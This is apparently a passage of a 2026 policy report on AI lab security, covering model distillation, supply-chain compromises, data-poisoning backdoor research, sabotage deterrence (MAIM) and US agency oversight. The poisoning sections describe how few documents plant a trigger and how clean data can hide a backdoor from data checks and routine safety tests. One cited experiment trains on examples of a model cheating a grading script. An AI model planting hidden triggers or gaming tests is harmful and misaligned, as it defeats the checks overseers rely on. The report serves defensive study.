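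A direct way to test whether these companies' models depend on distillation would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data. Chinese labs could do this, but none of the accusers has published such a comparison. Until someone does, it is safer to say only that distillation saved the companies time and money.

### Does blocking distillation encourage theft?

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that model weights become a more attractive target as it closes off easier ways to get a model's abilities. The formula supports this. Suppose that ending distillation widened the gap between Chinese and American models from three months to six. If it took a month to get a stolen copy working, the gain from stealing a new public model would rise from two months to five.

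The distillers' behaviour so far offers less support for this. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba switched to another. Z.AI tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, which has stronger safeguards, but eventually gave up. Its employees then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model because they thought both had weaker safeguards. In both cases the company looked for an easier way to distill. But Anthropic might not have seen an attempted theft in the records that showed the distillation, so these cases can't rule one out.

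Distillation and theft also tend to attract different groups. A company can run a distillation campaign with money, engineers and a proxy service, but few companies could steal weights from a well-defended lab without a government's help. Google suggests that attackers rarely target models directly because they can distill them, which fits Anthropic's argument. But the distillers Google saw were private companies and researchers, not the state hackers who would be most capable of theft.

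If one lab improves its defences against distillation, distillers will probably turn first to its competitors. The incentive to steal models would grow mainly if all the leading labs blocked distillation together, which Lawfare doubted the United States could bring about. It would also grow if labs kept more of their best models internal, because distillers cannot access those.

Tighter chip controls would slow China's own progress, making a stolen model more valuable, but they would also limit how many copies a thief could run. That limit would barely affect an intelligence service that needs only two servers.

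## Could a state corrupt or disable a model instead of stealing it?

A state can disable the data centres that AI models run on, as Iran did to three of Amazon's in March 2026. Secretly corrupting a frontier model is harder. Researchers have planted hidden behaviour in small models with surprisingly little text, but they have not shown that it would survive everything a lab does to train and test its best models.

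### From the chip to the customer

What an attacker could change depends on the link in the technical supply chain:

| Link | What an attacker could change | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data-centre equipment | Circuits or start-up software, to leak data or cause faults | Vetted suppliers, inspection of samples, machines that check their own start-up code |
| Open-source software | Code that runs on developers' computers or training servers | Fixed versions, a delay before installing new releases, isolated systems for building software |
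| Training data | Web pages or datasets, to teach the model hidden behaviour | Filtering, records of where data came from, tests of the finished model |
| Labelling contractors | The example answers and ratings that shape a model's behaviour | Vetting, several workers on the same task, a limit on each person's share |
| Deployment | The stored weights, the model's standing instructions, or its answers on their way to the user | Checks that files are unaltered, two-person approval, monitoring |

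Hardware is the hardest part of the supply chain for a lab to check, because the lab can't examine every circuit in a chip. Tampering with chips takes time and access to a manufacturer, so it suits a state better than a criminal gang. Supplying bad training data is easier. The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview in the spring only sent it queries, but a worker planted by a state could try to change a model by submitting bad training examples.

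### The LiteLLM compromise

Attacks on open-source software are the best documented. LiteLLM is a package that lets a program send requests to many companies' models through one interface. Developers download it more than 95 million times a month, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public repository for Python software.

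The malicious code did not appear in the project's public source code, so developers could not have found it by reading the source. Both versions ran the code when a program loaded the infected file. The second also ran it whenever Python started on the machine, even for unrelated work. The attackers wanted credentials, and LiteLLM holds many of them because it connects to so many services.

Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traced the attack to a campaign that had begun five days earlier with the compromise of Trivy, a security tool that companies use to scan software for flaws. Researchers believe a group called TeamPCP was responsible. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* reports that the software company Sonatype described the culprits as cybercriminals and that Trend Micro found the campaign did not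 specifically target AI infrastructure.

LiteLLM's attackers and the North Korea-linked group that hijacked the Axios code library the same month both wanted something they could sell or use quickly. Neither is known to have tried to corrupt a model. A more patient attacker could use the same kind of compromise to alter training data or weights if the stolen credentials gave access to them.

### How many documents does a backdoor take?

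Earlier researchers assumed that a poisoner would need to control a certain percentage of the web text in a lab's training data. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document started with ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They counted the attack as successful if the model produced gibberish after the trigger but wrote normally without it.

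The researchers trained 72 models. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The 13-billion-parameter model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text did not protect it. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of its 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

Souly and colleagues then tested other behaviours. They resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned two finished models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to obey harmful requests only when they came with a trigger. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.) In each case, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. With Llama, this held even when the researchers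 increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Souly and colleagues noted that labs often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, but that few researchers have studied how practical this would be.

### When clean data makes the poison stronger

To guard against poisoning, a lab might test each batch of data before using it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for poisoned data to pass such a test. The team ran most of its experiments on Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and repeated some on Gemma 3 4B, a smaller Google model.

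In their main experiment, the researchers told Qwen to answer only in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen on these lists alone, it never answered in German, even after extra training. They then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users or for nobody in particular. After training on this mixture, Qwen answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

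Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It links German to the task, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without German, and this leaves the name as the better explanation. The share of the hidden behaviour that the model picks up is

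L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the values that the researchers chose for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples and perfectly matched clean data give:

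| Clean examples added | Predicted share of the behaviour learned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 76% |

If the clean data is unrelated to the poisoned task, q is 0 and the figure stays at 3% no matter how much clean data the lab adds. This broadly matches the experiments, where the German answers disappeared when the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions. But the formula is only a rough guide, and it doesn't explain why enough poisoned data sometimes works without any clean data.

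The number-list trick works only if the model that writes the lists and the model that learns from them start from the same base. An outsider would probably need the lab's own model or a closely related one, so stolen weights would help. But Clarke and colleagues also produced the effect without a shared base. They trained Qwen to use obsolete 19th-century names when naming birds for Michael. With 600 such examples, it adopted a 19th-century persona in 8% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised the figure to 72%, although the AI model that judged the answers was lenient.

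In a third experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on tasks under an instruction that asked it only to pass the grading script. Qwen trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when it received the same instruction. When the researchers replaced 80% of the examples with clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate under a normal instruction stayed at about 4%, so a routine safety test would have missed the change.

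A batch of data can therefore be harmful even if a model trained on it alone behaves well. A lab would have to test a model trained on the whole mixture, preferably with the unusual features of each source as possible triggers. Removing those features might be easier. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from the number lists, the backdoor vanished in all nine versions they tried. They suggest that labs remove the templates and tags that identify where data came from, but they haven't tested this as a defence.

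### How far is this from corrupting a frontier model?

Souly and colleagues' result held across a 22-fold range of model sizes and may well extend further, but they did not test larger models. A model with a trillion parameters would be about 77 times the size of the largest one they trained. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only small language models on data they had made themselves, and did not study initial training.

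The behaviours tested, gibberish and German output, were also simple and easy to measure. A state would want something more useful, such as a model that writes subtly insecure code for one country's defence contractors. Souly and colleagues left open whether complex behaviour would take more poisoned documents. An attacker could presumably publish thousands instead of 250, but would also have to get them past the lab's filters without knowing which web pages the lab will use.

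The largest uncertainty is whether a backdoor would survive the several later stages of training that labs use to make a model helpful and safe. Souly and colleagues did not test their backdoors against realistic versions of these stages. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and earlier studies of the question by other researchers were inconclusive.

Finally, the attacker has to get the trigger in front of the model. This is easier than it used to be, because AI agents read web pages, emails and code written by strangers. A state could put the trigger in any of these and wait for the victim's agent to read it.

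A state could probably get some poisoned text into a frontier model's training data. It is unknown whether that text could make the model do something useful to the state years later without anyone noticing. Theft is more reliable, because a thief can check immediately that the stolen model works.

### Do Chinese models bring hidden flaws with them?

American and European companies that download Chinese open-weight models worry instead that the supplier is the attacker. Chinese labs promote these models heavily. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that some analysts see this partly as an effort to spread Chinese technology and influence technical standards.

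CAISI and SaferAI each tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and found poor safeguards. Both findings are about which user requests the model will carry out. They are good reasons for a company to add its own safeguards before offering the model to the public, but they do not show that anyone planted a hidden flaw, because a lab that spends little on safety training would get the same results.

A clean result also would not prove that a model is safe, because a tester has to guess the trigger. In the German experiment, a tester who tried every name except Michael would have found nothing. A tester could check each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary, but those words can form 125 trillion three-word phrases. The trigger could also be a date, a programming task or a customer's name.

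Holding a model's weights lets companies run as many tests as they like, look for suspicious patterns inside the model and train it further on clean data, which may weaken a backdoor. They can also keep the model away from important systems and check the code it writes. If they run it on their own machines, their documents don't go to the developer, as they would with a service in China. None of these measures reliably removes a well-hidden backdoor, so it is reasonable for a power company or an army to consider where a model comes from. Origin matters much less for low-stakes uses such as translating menus.

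Foreign users of closed American models can't inspect the weights, so they have to trust both the company and the government that regulates it.

### Iran's strikes on data centres

Disabling a model requires much less subtlety than corrupting one. On 1 March 2026, during a war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third facility, in Bahrain, and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power failures and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Banking, payment and ride-hailing services in the Gulf went down for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

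The damage was worse than it first appeared. AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres separate enough that one group can keep working if another fails. In April a second zone in Bahrain went down and took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three zones in the Emirates (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already moved elsewhere. The company doesn't expect to give another update on Bahrain until early 2027, almost a year after the first strike.

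Iran also threatened a site built specifically for AI. On 3 April a general in the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, released a video of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. Iran said it would strike the campus if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. Days earlier the Guard had named 18 American technology companies as legitimate targets, but The Next Web (2026) reported that the video was the first time it had singled out a particular installation for destruction.

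AWS's statements describe lost customer data and services, not lost AI models. A lab can protect its weights from such an attack by keeping a copy on another continent, though every extra copy gives thieves another target. A lab can't easily duplicate a data center full of chips, so an attack on its largest training site could delay its next model by months without destroying the current one.

### Would the threat of sabotage stop a race?

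In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, argued that great powers would use such threats to restrain each other. They named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every kind of thinking. The argument runs roughly as follows:

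1. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that it could dominate every other state, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons.
2. The likeliest route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and a small lead quickly becomes a huge one. The developer might also lose control of the result, which would endanger everyone.
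3. Rivals would see this coming and could not trust promises of restraint, so they would treat the project as a threat to their survival.
4. They could sabotage it, because AI development depends on large, visible data centres, fragile supply chains and poorly protected labs.
5. Knowing this, a state would hold back from a bid for dominance, or negotiate.

This was partly a forecast and partly advice that states should make the arrangement more stable by discussing thresholds, agreeing on inspections and starting with the mildest forms of sabotage. Governments have previously attacked technology they feared. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's.

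Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimated the probabilities in a version of the argument in which the United States leads and China threatens. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gave a 60% chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The combined probability is about 25%, but it is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Lowering each by ten percentage points gives 15%, and raising each by ten gives 39%.

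### What China says it fears

China's public statements offer some support for the idea that it feels threatened, but not by superintelligence in particular. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published an article on AI risks. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find software flaws quickly and in large numbers, which put China's critical information infrastructure at serious risk.

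The first of Chen's six risks was political: hostile groups could use AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. He also complained about espionage, American export controls and closed-source AI. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China, and he did not discuss China's own hacking, which Beijing routinely denies.

American officials have expressed much the same fear of AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure, so Chen's concern is credible even though his article also served as propaganda. But fear of better hacking tools is not the fear behind MAIM. A government worried about its power grid would improve its defences, and perhaps steal or copy the tools, without needing to bomb a data centre. The day after Chen's article, China's internet regulator named "loss of control" as a core risk in its new AI guidance, which comes closer to the fear behind MAIM. But Delaney notes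 that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

### The main objections

Critics doubt that a state could tell when to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay giving its author's personal view, points out that developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign spy agency would know less. The proposal relies on threats to obtain inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to threaten. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects, and that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM.

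The threshold for sabotage is also unclear. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford contrasts nuclear deterrence, where an attack is unmistakable, with AI's gradual takeover of research. Anthropic's staff already use an unreleased model to automate engineering, and it would be hard to say when this became intolerable to China. A developer could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an attack on a power grid is much easier to recognise than a gradual change in how a lab does research.

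Sabotage might fail, too. Labs save copies of a model throughout its training, so if they notice tampering they can go back to the last good one. MIRI's author recalls that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games he saw, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue.

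Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it only causes delay. A state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose less alarming methods. This is a more modest claim than the name "assured malfunction" implies, since the project would only be slowed. Delay may be enough if both sides want time to negotiate, but not if one side believes that succeeding a few months later would still give it permanent dominance.

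The most serious danger is escalation. Rehman and colleagues warn that a state might attack too early because it has poor intelligence about its rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a race to superintelligence creates this danger anyway, and that agreed steps and regular communication would reduce it. They are right that critics should compare MAIM with an uncontrolled race, not with peace. But a government that had publicly threatened sabotage would be under pressure to carry it out, so the policy could itself make escalation more likely.

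MAIM also requires each side's projects to remain visible and vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney lists not pursuing SL5 security among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might adopt. But the weaknesses that would let China disrupt an American model could also let China, or someone else, steal it.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that making labs very hard to hack carries a risk, because a state that wanted to stop a rival would have only missiles left to threaten it with. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, still favour greater resilience, so that attacks achieve less and states have less reason to launch them. The disagreement is about whether a state that can't quietly sabotage a rival's project would give up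 or turn to more violent means. Iran's strikes are weak evidence on this question, because they came after a war had already begun.

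## What do national-security agencies do to protect the labs?

American security agencies warn the labs about foreign hackers, test some of their models and offer technical help. A lab can turn down almost all of this. President Trump signed two directives on AI and national security in June 2026, but neither gave an agency the power to require a particular level of security at a lab. The government's firmest demands concern whether the military can rely on the models it buys.

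### Who can require what

| Body | What it can offer a lab | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Intelligence on attackers, technical advice, classified testing | Security measures on military and intelligence systems, which affect a lab only if it supplies them |
| CISA | Warnings, guidance, help with coordinating fixes | Action by civilian federal agencies, through binding directives |
| FBI | Warnings, and an investigation after a break-in | Evidence in a criminal case, with a warrant or subpoena |
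| CAISI | Tests before release, work on standards | Nothing |
| ODNI and the intelligence agencies | Findings about foreign AI programmes and spies | Nothing from a lab |

The FBI has the strongest legal tools, but it can only investigate crimes it knows about. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about its 2023 break-in.

Some of the help is public. The NSA and the FBI joined CISA in the September advisory on distillation, and in October they and other agencies published guidance on Chinese government-linked hackers who combine automated and hands-on techniques to get at sensitive data. These advisories are useful to any company, but a lab that a foreign intelligence service has singled out needs something more specific, such as a warning that the service is preparing to approach one of the lab's employees. Only an intelligence agency is likely to have that information.

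CAISI's work depends on agreements with the companies. According to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, the three companies agreed in May 2026 to share early versions of their models, and CAISI leads tests of the models' capabilities and security. But testing a model's security does not involve inspecting the building or network that holds its weights.

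### The executive order of 2 June

The first of the two directives, Executive Order 14409, covers AI and cybersecurity. Trump signed it after calling off an earlier version in May. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the final version set 30 days of early government access to new models, down from 90 in earlier drafts.

The official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a system that works as follows:

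1. The agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting CISA's director and several White House and defence officials.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
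4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. The government could therefore have a model more than a month before ordinary customers do.

CISA has a larger role in protecting other organisations than in protecting the labs. Trump told it to issue binding directives that speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. CISA and the NSA also advise the Treasury on a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

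Developers don't have to take part in any of this. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted that the order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models. The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But that disclaimer limits only that section, so the government keeps its powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

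The order lists protecting American intellectual property from theft among its aims, but it sets no rules for how a lab should guard its weights. The closest provision is a condition on early access that requires the government to protect what developers share with it from hackers and its own insiders. That condition is sensible because each new group with access to an unreleased model gives foreign services more people to try to recruit.

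### Memorandum 11

The second directive deals with the labs' security more directly. Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June. It is mainly about getting AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies faster, but one paragraph of White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days, by 3 October. The purpose is to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. The partnerships may include:

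- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which friendly attackers test an AI system
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and digital security for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

This list covers several of the gaps outside specialists have found. RAND expected that a lab would need the agencies' help to reach SL5, and Thiergart and colleagues doubted that a private company could vet its staff well enough without the government. But companies have to be willing, and the agencies "may" provide anything on the list but don't have to provide any particular item. The memorandum also sets aside no money for this help.

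Two other paragraphs could matter to the labs. One requires a joint strategy, also within 120 days, that includes baseline security practices for AI in national-security agencies. It would affect labs mainly as suppliers. The other requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States, which could help the agencies see which foreign programmes would gain most from a theft.

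The memorandum replaced National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's directive on the same subject. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* said the old document had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. But *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil-liberties group EPIC, accused the administration of offering only lip service to constitutional rights and privacy.

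### The rule against switching off a military system

Memorandum 11 is much firmer about suppliers' obligations to the military. National-security agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no "commercial entity or adversary" can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A company can break this rule simply by having the capability, even if it does nothing hostile.

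The rule improves security by removing the supplier's remote access, which a hacker who took over the supplier's systems could use to switch off or alter the model. Attackers have used this route against other kinds of software. But the rule also means a developer that finds a dangerous flaw in its model needs the government's approval before making a material change to fix it, and the government has to guard its own copy.

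Agency heads must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, even if they are only subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. The law firm Crowell expects agencies to turn the memorandum's principles into contract terms (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). A lab could therefore lose its government business for keeping a way to disable a military system, but it loses only the help if it ignores the offer of protection.

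### What the government has kept secret

The agencies had the early-access framework ready by the start of August. On 4 August the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In a letter dated 9 September, a group of AI-policy advocates asked Trump to release it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

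There is a good case for keeping part of the system secret. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could tune their models to them and foreign services would learn what the agency looks for. But the executive order classifies only the testing process and does not call for secrecy about the framework. A spy would learn much less from the conditions on which a company shares its model, or from how the government helps choose trusted partners. These details matter a good deal to competitors. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) cites critics who warned that officials might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

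Memorandum 11 has a classified annex, due by 3 September, on "sensitive national security issues". Outsiders cannot tell whether it contains detailed plans for protecting labs or nothing on the subject. There is little public evidence that the partnerships have improved any lab's defences.

The government may also be doing more than it admits. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" but named neither the models nor the legal basis, so it isn't clear whether officials gave orders or companies agreed to requests. The difference may be small for a lab that hopes to keep selling to the government.

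### What became of the "AI Force"?

On 19 September 2026, Trump announced that he would form an "AI Force" and compared it to Space Force, the military branch he created in his first term (ABC News, *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'*, 2026). He gave few details of its mission, authority or place in the government (Graham, *Trump wants an 'AI Force.' What would that actually look like?*, 2026).

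On 29 September the White House presented an executive order and an accord with AI companies, both using the administration's new term for advanced AI, "super intelligence" (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, who had replaced Gabbard as Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

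The White House's AI task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the group has 120 days, which would end in mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk, including cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure.

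The task force's most relevant project for the labs' security is a system for them to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and other incidents. Emil Michael, a senior defence official and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build it. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group's leaders told companies "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". But the group did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, and Trump has called the accord with the companies "morally binding", which does not make it legally binding. The government would therefore have to rely on other leverage, including its contracts, to enforce prompt reporting.

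### Code-breaking research and the NSA's request

In the second half of 2026, the labs' work on encryption became a new kind of secret for the agencies to worry about. VandeHei reported that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The labs had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

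The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. The New York Times reported this on 3 December, citing people familiar with the matter. The Times said the request was made some weeks earlier, according to Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but could not establish whether all the labs had agreed.

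The public learned of the findings on 2 December, when the NSA told the owners of national-security systems, which hold classified and military information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer encryption methods are designed to withstand quantum computers and use different mathematics from the methods in wide use today. In its notice, the agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). It aimed its guidance mainly at national-security systems and their contractors, telling them to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use (Matishak and Martin (2026), *Feds*). Some of the agency's existing requirements were already due to take effect on 1 January (Otto (2026), *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant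 encryption*).

The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true. Foreign services are already collecting encrypted messages, hoping to read them later, so an agency with secrets that must last for decades has reason to hurry even if nobody can break the encryption yet.

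Neither notice named the broken or weakened methods, and outsiders tried to work out which they were. Eight large technology companies endorsed the advice. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which had been briefed, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves, the two main families of encryption on the web, were affected. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an American official who said that people didn't have to hoard food.

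On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and promptly reported them to the government. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods. They plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

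The companies did not announce a pause. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Citing it seems to be a polite objection to the reported request. Clayton responded the same day by calling cooperation between the companies and the government "essential".

On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The two accounts may be compatible, because an agency could ask two companies to stop one line of research without slowing AI in general.

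### Protector, customer and code-breaker

The NSA's protective role gave it a strong reason to want a pause. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption. The fear was reasonable, since reviewers had rated both companies' defences as inadequate against skilled government hackers. A pause would leave fewer new findings to steal, but it wouldn't protect those the labs already hold or prevent a Chinese lab from reaching the same result independently.

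The NSA is part of the Department of War, which is also a customer of AI companies. In May 2026 the department agreed to put eight companies' AI products on its classified networks. Memorandum 11 then ordered the department and the intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly. An agency in this position wants the labs to be secure, but it also wants early access to their newest models, and companies may find it hard to refuse a favour to a government that buys from them.

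Finally, the NSA breaks foreign codes, so a weakness in widely used encryption that endangers Americans can also help the agency read other countries' messages. Confining the research to a small team that works with the NSA would keep the findings from thieves and give the agency early knowledge of the flaws. The request is consistent with wanting to protect the findings, wanting to use them, or both.

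Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses in encryption. The agency claims to be the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, and documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed that it had put backdoors into hardware and standards. Soghoian argues that if the NSA found the weaknesses earlier and kept them secret to exploit them, it denied everyone else years in which to replace the vulnerable encryption calmly. He offers no evidence that it did, and says that only people with access to classified information can know.

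The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying. Soghoian considers the process biased towards secrecy and doubts that it even covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He thinks people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in these decisions.

The NSA's conduct in December counts somewhat in its favour. It issued the warning sooner than the companies expected, even though foreign governments can follow the same advice, which will make their messages harder for the agency to read. But at least two companies had found the weaknesses independently, so the NSA could not have expected them to stay secret for long. The case therefore doesn't show how the agency behaves when it alone knows of a flaw.

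The executive order creates a similar problem with pre-release models. A model that is good at finding flaws is valuable to an agency that hacks foreign systems, and the NSA may have it for weeks before the defenders do. The order provides for restrictions on how the government uses these models. Whether those restrictions prevent the NSA from using the models to find flaws for its own operations depends on the terms of the framework, which the White House won't publish.

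VandeHei gives the usual reply, that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models and handle an encryption crisis. This claim is too strong about testing models, because CAISI also tests them. It is much more convincing about knowledge of state hackers, because the NSA spies on foreign services and understands their methods partly from carrying out similar operations. Even Soghoian, who is no admirer of the agency, found it the most useful source of technical information in December. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the civilian body responsible for encryption standards, published a short statement that named no affected method.

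But this expertise only justifies having the NSA advise the labs, not letting it decide what to disclose or which models need special treatment. Rep. Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to have a civilian-led body oversee frontier AI, told Nolan that the work belongs "in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Such an agency could still draw on the NSA's intelligence, but it would need enough experts of its own to recognise when the NSA's advice served the code-breakers better than the public. The December episode suggests that the civilian side does not yet have those experts, or does not let them speak.

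### Britain's arrangement

Britain assigns model testing to the AI Security Institute, which is outside its intelligence agencies and publishes some of its results. Neither the institute nor the NCSC can order a lab to improve its security.

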